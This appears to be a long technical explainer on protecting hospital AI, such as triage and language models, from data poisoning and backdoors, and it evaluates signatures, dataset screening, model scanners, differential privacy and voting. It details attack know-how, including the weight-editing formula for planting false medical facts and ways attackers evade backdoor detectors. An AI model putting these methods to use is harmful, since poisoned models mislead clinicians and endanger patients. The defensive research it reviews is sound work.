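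Hashes work well against this attack. The dataset's compiler publishes a hash of each original image, and users discard any download that doesn't match. This check also discards images that a website has only resized or recompressed, and it doesn't help if the original was already poisoned.

Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month at predictable times, so an attacker can time edits to be copied before volunteers undo them. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest copying pages in random order, or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them.

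Data collected by crawling the web has no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This is a contribution limit applied to websites instead of accounts. It fails if one attacker controls many sites, and it would exclude most rare material. The agencies say organisations that can't check such data properly should not use it until better trust infrastructure exists.

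Two other pieces of the agencies' advice look weaker. They suggest adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that over 20 times as much clean text did not weaken their backdoor. The agencies also say that a gradual change in a model's performance probably indicates drift, while an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. But an insider who adds 20 images per cycle would cause a gradual change, and one who targets a small group of patients might barely affect overall performance.

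### Bought and downloaded models

A developer can sign a model the same way the clinic signs its X-rays. The Open Source Security Foundation has published a standard format for this, and its *Case Study* (2025) reports that two large model-sharing sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have adopted it. The hospital checks the signature when it downloads the model and again before running it. It can also keep a registry of approved versions and refuse to run any others.

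A digital signature protects only the files it covers. A language model comes with settings files and with templates that arrange the user's question before the model reads it. Developers commonly sign the weights (the model's parameters) but leave these other files open to editing. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) exploits that gap. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature each time the model runs would prevent the attack, but sites that share open models rarely require this.

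Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. Someone, often a volunteer, compresses the model to fit on ordinary computers by storing each weight with less precision. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on the sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded the software environment used for the compression, so an outsider could not rebuild any of the files from the published record alone to confirm that it was a faithful copy. A signature from the volunteer would show who made the copy, but not whether they had altered the model before signing it.

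The problem looks fixable. For models from four of the collections, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on a standard processor after supplying two settings that the publishers had left out. One compiler setting gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A hospital can also compress the signed original itself. It shouldn't accept a copy that is only close to the original, because Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit could evade their statistical comparison.

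Some model files can also run hidden code when someone opens them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends file formats that store only weights and cannot run code, and says these formats rarely have significant drawbacks.

### Planting false medical facts

An attacker who can edit an unprotected model file can plant false medical statements in the model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer. They tested the method on 1,025 biomedical facts, using open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

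The layer works somewhat like a lookup table. It receives a list of numbers k, which represents a subject such as insulin, and multiplies it by a grid of weights W. The result, v = Wk, represents what the model associates with that subject. The attacker chooses a false association v′, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar, and replaces W with

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here C describes how the layer's inputs normally vary, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v′, so the subject now leads to the false association. The formula concentrates the change on inputs similar to k and leaves most other answers unchanged.

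The models repeated the false statements even when the researchers reworded the questions. The models' perplexity on ordinary text did not change, so a general test of language quality would have missed the attack. In a separate test using questions from the US medical licensing exam, an altered version of Meta's Llama 3 8B answered differently from the original model 36% of the time.

Comparing hashes would reveal this attack if the hospital had a trustworthy hash of the original model, since changing a single weight changes the hash. Han and colleagues propose such a comparison, along with a permanent history of changes and medical tests before each update, but they did not test these measures in large deployments. Their scenario also includes models that researchers download, fine-tune for medicine and upload for others, as they often do. Fine-tuning legitimately changes the weights, so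 the new hash will differ from the original whether or not someone has also planted false facts.

| What the attacker does | Would checking a signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Edits the weights after the developer signs them | Yes |
| Edits a template or settings file | Only if the signature covers that file |
| Alters a compressed copy and signs it | No, but rebuilding the copy from the signed original could |
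| Uploads an altered medical version under their own name | No |
| Poisons the data or edits the weights before the developer signs | No |

### Evidence from vendors

Where a signature can't help, the hospital depends on what the vendor knows and is willing to disclose. A component inventory, or AI bill of materials, lists the models, datasets and software in a product. CISA and its G7 partners published voluntary minimum contents for these inventories in 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). An inventory helps a hospital find every product that contains a model after someone discovers a problem with that model, but it doesn't show that a component is clean.

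For US health care, the most detailed advice on buying AI is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026). The council is a coalition of health care organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. The guide divides a purchase into seven phases, from deciding whether the hospital needs AI to retiring the system, and recommends closer scrutiny where failure could do more harm. It gives AI-driven triage as an example of a high-impact use, the second most serious category.

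The council suggests 69 AI-specific questions for vendors, including where the training data came from, whether the vendor can trace it to the model's outputs, and what controls prevent poisoning. The answers are only as reliable as the vendor, and the council says that vendors leave some AI security risks unreported. A hospital can ask for test results and audit reports to support the answers. The NSA's suggestion that vendors certify their data free of "known compromised data" has a similar limit, since a vendor can honestly sign that statement without checking the data thoroughly.

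The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests contracts that give the hospital 30 days' notice of routine updates, a trial in a test environment first, and the right to delay or reject an update. Staff should check the security settings after each update, because updates sometimes reset them. The council also advises treating AI agents, programs that can take actions on their own, as a new kind of insider, each with its own identity and only the access it needs. An AI scribe in the hospital network should therefore write notes under its own account, so that staff can find them all if the scribe turns out to be faulty.

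These recommendations are voluntary and don't cover AI that a hospital develops itself. If the network trains its own triage model, it has to ask its own engineers the same questions.

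## Screening for poisoned records and backdoored models

Access controls don't stop an authorised person from adding a false record, so the next layer examines the records. The hospital usually starts by training a trial model on all the suspect data, including any poisoned records, and then looks at how that model handles each record.

A neural network turns an image into successive lists of numbers, called features or activations. The later lists reflect what the network relies on for its answer. If the trial model has learned to call any X-ray with a faint square "not urgent", the square will strongly affect the later lists, even if a radiologist can't see it.

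### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method that looks for a small group of records pulling in one direction. For the triage model it works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset.
2. Take every image labelled "not urgent" and record its features rᵢ from one of the later layers.
3. Compute the average r̄ and subtract it from each image's features, which centres them on zero.
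4. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most (the top singular direction).
5. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄)·v)².
6. Remove the highest-scoring images, do the same for every other label, and train a new model from scratch.

The method works because a group of images far from the rest stretches the variation of the whole class towards itself. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate nearly all the poison from the clean images if

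‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε.

The left side is the squared distance between the average features of the clean and poisoned images. σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class.

The smaller the poisoned share, the further apart the groups must be for the method to be sure of working. If the insider's 250 images join 1,000 genuine examples of a rare finding, ε is 20% and a distance of 5.5σ is enough. If they join 800,000 "not urgent" images, the sufficient distance rises to about 139σ. The method may work at shorter distances, since Tran and colleagues did not look for the minimum. Still, a large class probably helps to hide poison, even where it does little to weaken the poison's effect.

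The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To one class, they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images that each carried a small mark. In most tests, one round of removal left no more than a few poisoned images. In the worst test, 57 of 250 survived, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 74% to 2% after retraining.

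The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method then removes 1.5 times that number from every class, including the clean ones. If the guess is 250, the method removes 375 images from each class, which is less than 0.05% of a class of 800,000 but more than a third of a class of 1,000.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) is based on the observation that a model can give two images the same label for different reasons. For example, a backdoored model labels a healthy chest image "not urgent" because of the lungs, but gives a poisoned image that label because of the square the attacker added.

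Their method also trains a model on the suspect data. It takes the features from the last hidden layer, groups them by label and compresses each image's features to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters by assigning every image to the nearer of two centres, moving each centre to the average of its images, and repeating until the clusters stop changing.

Because k-means produces two clusters even in a clean class, the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried several:

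- **Relative size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, though two poisoned classes scored about 0.1.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and asks it to label the missing images. If it calls most of a "not urgent" cluster urgent, the original labels were probably false. This was the most reliable check, but it requires another round of training.

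In tests on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, the method separated nearly all the poisoned data from the clean data, but the poison made up 10% or more of the target class. With 250 poisoned images among 800,000, the split would more likely follow some ordinary difference, such as frontal and side views. The features of poisoned and clean images also do not separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

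### Combining the two on chest X-rays

If the two methods make different mistakes, combining them should help. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tested this in September 2026 on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays with 4,708 training images. The attack put a small white square in the corner of 1%, 5% or 10% of the images and changed their labels. The study included five models trained at each poisoning rate and five trained on clean data.

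The fused score gives equal weight to an image's spectral rank within its class and whether clustering flagged it. The study measured the spectral and fused scores by AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Clustering only flags an image or doesn't, so the table shows the share of poisoned images it flagged.

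| Dataset and poison rate | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral alone (AUROC) | Clustering alone (poison caught) | Fused (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

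Fusion beat spectral signatures alone in five of the six settings. The study doesn't establish that fusion beat clustering alone, because AUROC and the share of poisoned samples caught are different measures. In one X-ray run, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, while a rule that required both methods to agree caught only 145.

In the last row both methods failed, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Clustering flagged nothing, probably because the software ignores any cluster that makes up more than 35% of its class. That rule prevents false alarms in clean classes, but here half the target class was poisoned. The paper does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the cause may be that it scores images by their distance from the class average. When half the class is poisoned, that average lies midway between the clean and poisoned images,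 so both are about equally far from it.

The milder decline at lower rates seems to come largely from ranking images within their class. If a third of a class is poisoned, even a perfect ranking places the poisoned images throughout the top third, giving them the same ranks as the top third of images in every clean class.

Clustering flagged none of the clean X-rays, but in two of the five clean CIFAR-10 runs it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, or about 3%. The runs differed only in the random starting point of training, and the cause of these false positives is unknown.

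The X-ray results are encouraging, but the images were only 28 pixels wide and the trigger was a solid square. Even at the lowest poison rate, poisoned images made up 3.7% of the target class, about 120 times the share in the hospital's "not urgent" class. The study also did not test attacks designed to avoid detection.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose the hospital has a detector that catches 95% of poisoned images and falsely flags 1% of clean ones. It runs the detector on the million X-rays, 250 of them poisoned.

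| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned images | 238 | 12 |
| 999,750 clean images | 9,998 | 989,752 |

Only 238 of the 10,236 flagged images (2.3%) are poisoned, because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by about 4,000 to 1. At one minute per image, a radiologist would need about 171 hours to read all the flagged images.

Reviewers would also find ordinary labelling errors. If 2% of the clean flagged images have wrong labels, there would be about 200 of these errors in addition to the 238 poisoned images. Reviewers don't need to know whether a false label is a mistake or an attack, because correcting it is the right fix in either case and stops the model from learning a false association from that image. Chen and colleagues similarly repaired a poisoned digit classifier by giving the poisoned images their true labels and continuing training. This took 14 passes over those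 images, while training again from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

Using the access log to group flags by account can make them much more useful. If each technician adds 250 images per retraining cycle and the false alarm rate is 1%, a typical account gets two or three flags, while an account with 250 poisoned images gets about 238. If the insider spreads the poison over 13 accounts, each still gets about 20. Reviewers could start with those accounts instead of reading 10,236 images in random order. But a technician at a children's clinic might also get many flags, because children's chests look unusual in an archive of adults.

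The 12 missed images may be too few to keep the backdoor working, since 57 remaining images were not enough in the test. An attacker who expects the detector could plant more, but would need to plant 5,000 to have 250 left after a 95% catch rate. With a limit of 20 images per account, that takes 250 accounts instead of 13. This assumes the detector would still catch 95% of poisoned images made by someone who had studied it.

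### Rare diseases and small groups

A hospital might delete every flagged image automatically to save the 171 hours. It would lose about 1% of its clean data, and that loss would not be spread evenly. If the archive had 1,000 images of a rare lung disease and the detector flagged 20% of them because they look unlike the rest, the model would lose 200 examples of that disease, while the overall false alarm rate would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points.

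Better statistics can't fully solve this, because a trigger can look like a natural feature of the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats, kept the correct labels, and trained a model that tended to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Some unaltered photographs of cats also include hats. In another test, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball".

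Khaddaj and colleagues also define a feature's strength as the change in a model's output when the training set gains one more example with that feature. Backdoor triggers are strong by this definition, and the group's detector removes the examples that carry the strongest feature. But the group points out that one more picture of a rare dog breed also improves a model quickly, while one more picture with grass hardly matters. Such a detector could therefore flag the characteristic sign of a rare disease as a trigger.

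There is some contrary evidence. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, Chen and colleagues merged several digits, and each team's method still found the poison. But those tests combined groups of similar size, so they don't show what happens to a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 of its class.

Deleting unusual records can also make an attack on a small group easier. In the pneumonia example, there were 250 false cases and 300 correct ones, so 45% of the total were false. If screening removes 100 of the correct cases and misses the false ones, the false cases' share rises to 56%.

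A safer procedure is to quarantine flagged records and have someone who knows the disease or patient group review them. The hospital should also count flags by diagnosis and by group before it retrains. Privacy law restricts the data needed to count by ethnicity, but without that count nobody would notice that the screen had removed a fifth of one group's records.

### Poison with correct labels

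Spectral signatures and activation clustering work best when a poisoned image looks like one class but is labelled as another. Clean-label poison belongs to the target class, so its features can blend in with those of clean images in that class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them clean-label poison, and even specified which class to search. For most of the class pairs tested, none of the 135 images flagged was poisoned.

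People are also bad at spotting poisoned data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were left intact. If radiologists did equally badly, they would recognise only about 33 of the 238 poisoned images that the detector flagged. None of those images would have a false label to correct.

Nearest-neighbour cleaning suits feature collisions, a kind of clean-label attack. The attacker alters a "not urgent" X-ray so that the model's features for it resemble those of a particular urgent X-ray. The change is hard to see, but the image sits among urgent cases in feature space. For each training image, Deep k-NN finds the k others with the most similar features and flags the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. This works without a list of known poison, but it relies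 on the training labels being mostly right.

Other methods compare the data with a trusted subset of records that experts have checked. Many need 100 to 1,000 clean examples, and one uses a fifth of the training set. The subset has to be very clean. Han and colleagues cite a test in which one poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made a detector perform worse than random guessing.

SAGE, which Han and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses only 22 verified images on CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that experts have confirmed as poison. A separate network, trained on a different set of photographs, turns each image into features. SAGE then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned as

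ĝᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ ÷ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(τ · similarity(i, j)).

Here j runs over the verified images, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. Because 20 of the verified images are clean and two are poisoned, removal requires the poisoned ones to have, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones.

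Han and colleagues hid 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000. They tested three attacks, each at three strengths, that aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. The SAGE defence detected at least 480 of the 500 on average in every setting and kept the attack success rate at or below 5%. The table compares defences against one of the attacks, gradient matching, at medium strength. Gradient matching uses altered images to push the model's parameters towards misclassifying the chosen image.

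| Defence | Attack success | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 | 0 | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 5% | 897 | 480 | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 225 | 39 | 90.1% |
| EPIC (drops images isolated during training) | 5% | 20,174 | 60 | 87.9% |
| Meta-Sift (drops the 1,000 most suspect images) | 40% | 1,000 | 51 | 89.5% |

SAGE stopped the attack as well as EPIC did while discarding far less data. It still lowered accuracy on clean data by five percentage points, which in a hospital could harm more patients than an attack on one X-ray.

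SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this was enough to cut the success rate of one attack from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Activation clustering cut the success rate of one of these backdoors to 4% but left the other three at 89% or higher.

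On CIFAR-10, SAGE wrongly removed about 0.55% to 1% of the clean images against the three single-image attacks. At the same rates, it would remove about 5,500 to 10,200 clean X-rays from the hospital's archive, along with nearly all of the 250 poisoned ones. When Han and colleagues picked the verified clean images at random instead of balancing them across classes, false removals rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. A hospital would probably need verified examples from each disease and patient group.

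SAGE also needs two confirmed poisoned images, which an organization won't have before it discovers an attack. It therefore looks more useful for cleaning up after an incident, when investigators have found a few poisoned images and want to find the rest. Han and colleagues did not test it on medical images and warn that it may perform worse on them.

### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers later evaded the method of Chen and colleagues, who had thought this would be hard because an attacker who only supplies data doesn't control how the defender trains the model. Khaddaj and colleagues cite an attack that keeps the features of poisoned and clean images from separating, which defeats detectors that look for a separate group of poisoned images.

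Every defence relies on some assumption that an attacker can try to break. A detector that looks for small triggers can miss a large but natural one, such as a hat. A detector that assumes poison makes the model worse on clean data can miss clean-label poison that has no such effect.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who knew of the defence. Tests of over 73% of the defences used only easy image sets or relied on them heavily. When Abad and colleagues ran the spectral signatures defence on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, attacks that poisoned 1% of the data still succeeded 63.5% of the time on average. They used each defence's default settings, so some defences could probably perform better than they did in these tests. Many defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

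One defense is to keep part of the detector secret. An attacker who doesn't know SAGE's feature network or its 22 verified images can't directly calculate which poisoned images would pass. But the attacker could still make the poisoned images unlike each other, so that two confirmed examples reveal little about the rest. Han and colleagues expect that this variation would weaken the attack, but they did not test it.

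Khaddaj and colleagues reply by assuming that a backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the data, which is what their detector looks for. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to choose a weaker trigger. If some natural feature is stronger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor anyway. That may not help a hospital whose strongest feature is a sign of a rare disease, because the detector could flag those patients' records. Other defenders use training methods that can certify a prediction against a limited number of poisoned records without identifying them.

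### Scanning a finished model

A hospital that buys a model usually can't see the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes the best-known method, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for every label the model can give. A backdoor is a shortcut, so pushing any image into the attacker's target class should take a much smaller change than pushing it into any other class.

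For each label, the software searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn every image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The mask determines which pixels change and by how much. For each label, the software looks for the smallest mask that makes the model give that label to images from all other classes, then compares mask sizes across labels. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the anomaly index as the smallest mask's distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

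Suppose a model recognises five findings, and their masks cover 20, 50, 60, 70 and 85 pixels. The median size is 60. The distances from it are 40, 10, 0, 10 and 25, and their median is 10. The index for the smallest mask is 40 ÷ (1.48 × 10), or 2.7, so the label with that mask is suspect.

This test cannot work on a model with only two labels, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". The two masks are always equally far from their median, so the index is 1 ÷ 1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one mask is. The hospital would instead have to compare the masks with those from similar models it trusts.

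The scan can also produce false alarms and miss real backdoors. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reconstructed "trigger" for CIFAR-10 that looked like an aeroplane, so the model classified it as "airplane". In Abad and colleagues' tests, scanners detected successful backdoors that used simple patches but missed a successful clean-label backdoor.

The hospital should scan the exact file it will run. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. Neural Cleanse generally rated the uncompressed models as clean but found the backdoor in several compressed ones.

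The largest test of model scanning was TrojAI, a research programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models, but required a lot of computing power. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster and worked best on small models when the defender had similar models for comparison. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The teams also found many "natural" backdoors, which are shortcuts that models learned without an attacker. These complicate detection, but a hospital would still want to know about them.

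Language models are harder to scan because a trigger could be any phrase, topic or turn in a conversation. Reese and colleagues call older detection methods obsolete for these models. A Microsoft scanner from 2026 has made some progress by exploiting models' tendency to memorise their training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner gets a model to reproduce pieces of poisoned text, finds strings that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. On one task, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. It is best at finding fixed strings and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

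*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on such a case, a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A scan of the hospital's records assistant might therefore find a planted password but miss a backdoor that responds to a certain kind of patient.

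If a scan finds a backdoor, the hospital should not rely on a repaired copy of the model. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty without damaging the model's ordinary performance. The hospital can retrain its own triage model from an earlier snapshot of the data, but for a purchased model it needs a clean replacement from the vendor.

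## Training methods that limit any one contributor's influence

Screening will miss some poisoned records, so the next layer limits their effect on the model. The hospital network can add noise during training so that no single record has much influence, or train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. When several hospitals train a shared model, their coordinator can combine the updates using a method that reduces the influence of extreme ones. These methods also limit honest contributors, because they don't distinguish malicious data from legitimate but unusual data, such as records of a rare disease.

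### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people in a dataset. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

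P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S might be the set of all models that would rank a certain patient's X-ray as routine. The smaller ε is, the less one record can change the chance that training produces such a model. δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, and researchers usually set it to about 1 divided by the number of records. The definition limits both membership inference and poisoning because the model can't depend much on any one record.

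The usual way to train a neural network under this definition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It repeats five steps:

1. Take a small random batch of records and calculate each record's gradient gᵢ, the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error on that record.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C ÷ ‖gᵢ‖).
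3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

Each step uses up some privacy, and software called a privacy accountant keeps the running total ε.

Clipping helps against poisoning because a false label often produces a large error and therefore a long gradient. If C is 1 and a poisoned X-ray has a gradient of length 50, clipping shortens the gradient to 1, so the X-ray can't count as much as 50 ordinary images. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that gradients from poisoned data were much longer than those from clean data and pointed in different directions. In its tests, DP-SGD reduced the damage from crude poisoning and weakened targeted attacks that used one poisoned record. When targeted attacks used several records, DP-SGD only made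 them harder to carry out.

### From one record to 250

The definition covers one changed record, but an attacker can change many. To find the limit for k records, imagine changing them one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ. Let pⱼ be the probability that training on Dⱼ produces a model in S. With δ = 0, each link in the chain multiplies the probability by at most e^ε:

p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀, p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀, and so on up to pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀.

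With ε = 0.1 and 10 poisoned records, the factor is e¹, or about 2.7. If clean training had a 1% chance of producing a model that misses a certain patient's cancer, the attacker could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 1, four poisoned records could raise it to at most 55%, and with five the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker. With 250 records, the factor is e²⁵⁰, a number with 109 digits. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for 250 records would require an ε of 0.004, far below the value of 1 that medical researchers already consider strict.

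Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used the privacy bound to calculate the minimum number of records an attacker must change. They measure how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. To divide that measure by τ, the attacker must change at least (1/ε) · ln τ records. Dividing it by 100 takes at least five records at ε = 1 and 47 at ε = 0.1. The guarantee is weaker when δ is above zero, because each changed record also adds a small amount to the bound on an outcome's probability, and later changes multiply that amount. An attacker who changes enough records might then reach the goal exactly, which is impossible when δ is zero.

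The hospital could apply the same method to accounts instead of records by clipping the combined gradient of everything one technician added. The factor for an insider with 250 images and one account would then be 2.7 at ε = 1, but with 13 accounts it would still be about 440,000. The noise would also have to mask a technician's entire contribution instead of one image, which would reduce accuracy much more in a network with only 400 technicians.

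### Measured protection

DP-SGD does better in experiments than the bound suggests. *Amulet* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the 67,349 training examples had a nonsense word as a trigger and a label chosen by the attacker.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, ordinary training | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
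| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee allows a single record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 3,000, so it can't explain why 67 poisoned examples failed. Clipping and noise probably mask the effect of a small set of unusual examples, while 3,367 examples push the model in the same direction often enough to overcome them. *Amulet* also cites an analysis that attributes resistance to poisoning to clipping alone, at privacy settings too loose to guarantee anything. Ma and colleagues saw a similar gap between their attacks and the theoretical limit, but did not settle on a cause.

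A hospital shouldn't rely much on the gap. The attack was a standard one not designed for private training, so poison designed to get past DP-SGD might do better. In other experiments that *Amulet* cites, private models were easier to poison than ordinary ones. The insider's 250 images also fall between 67, where the defence worked, and 673, where it half failed.

The protection lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. The looser setting, ε = 8, stopped the 67-example attack almost as well, so a hospital concerned mainly about poisoning could start there.

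### What it costs patients

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and concluded that models can stay clinically acceptable at an ε of about 10, especially in imaging, but often lose a lot of accuracy at an ε of about 1. In one of the chest X-ray studies, the AUROC (here, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it) fell from 89.7% to 87.4% at ε = 7.9 and to 84.0% at ε = 0.5. Losses were larger for skin photographs, where accuracy dropped from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to 43% at ε = 3. Starting from a model already trained on other data consistently helped, though it also brings back the risk that the supplied model was poisoned.

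Averages like these may hide larger losses for small groups. Training that hardly lets 10 poisoned records change the model also hardly lets it learn from 10 real patients with a rare disease. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained private models on chest X-rays and on hospital data for predicting deaths, and found that large demographic groups disproportionately influenced the predictions. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derived limits on the error of a simple network trained with DP-SGD, and these also imply higher error for under-represented groups.

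Medical evidence on whether private training harms some patient groups more than others is mixed, partly because only five of the 74 studies in the review compared groups. One found that private training of a speech model hurt some age groups more than others. A study across several institutions found that the loss depended on how hard the diagnosis was and was unrelated to the size of the group. In that study, differences between groups stayed stable when ε was between 5 and 10. Poor tuning may explain some of the harm found in other studies. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites researchers who inferred that unequal losses arise mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for non-private training.

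There is no consensus on an acceptable ε. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* reports that biomedical researchers often aim for 2 or less, while 5 to 10 may be acceptable in consumer applications. These figures reflect privacy expectations, so a hospital that wants protection from poisoning has to test its own model at several values of ε and measure the results separately for each patient group.

### Partition and vote

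Voting gives a guaranteed limit on each record's influence that is easier to count. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and returns the most common answer. A hash of each record, including its label, decides which part it joins, so adding a record can change only one model and its vote.

Suppose the hospital splits its million X-rays into 250 parts of about 4,000 each. For one patient, 160 models vote "urgent" and 90 vote "not urgent". In the worst case, each poisoned image flips one vote, which takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by two. The answer is safe against

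(160 − 90) ÷ 2 = 35

added images. The 35th brings the vote to 125 each, so the exact number is 35 or 34 depending on how the hospital breaks ties. Relabelling an old image counts double, because its hash changes and the image leaves one part and joins another. The same vote therefore covers only 17 relabelled images.

This certificate also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate applies to the X-ray containing the trigger, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

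The insider's 250 images far exceed the certified 35, and even a unanimous vote of 250 to 0 would certify no more than 125. To cover 250 added images, the hospital could split the archive into 1,000 parts and would need a vote of at least 750 to 250. Each model would then learn from 1,000 images. A disease with 1,000 examples in the whole archive would appear about once in each part, and hardly any models would learn to recognise it.

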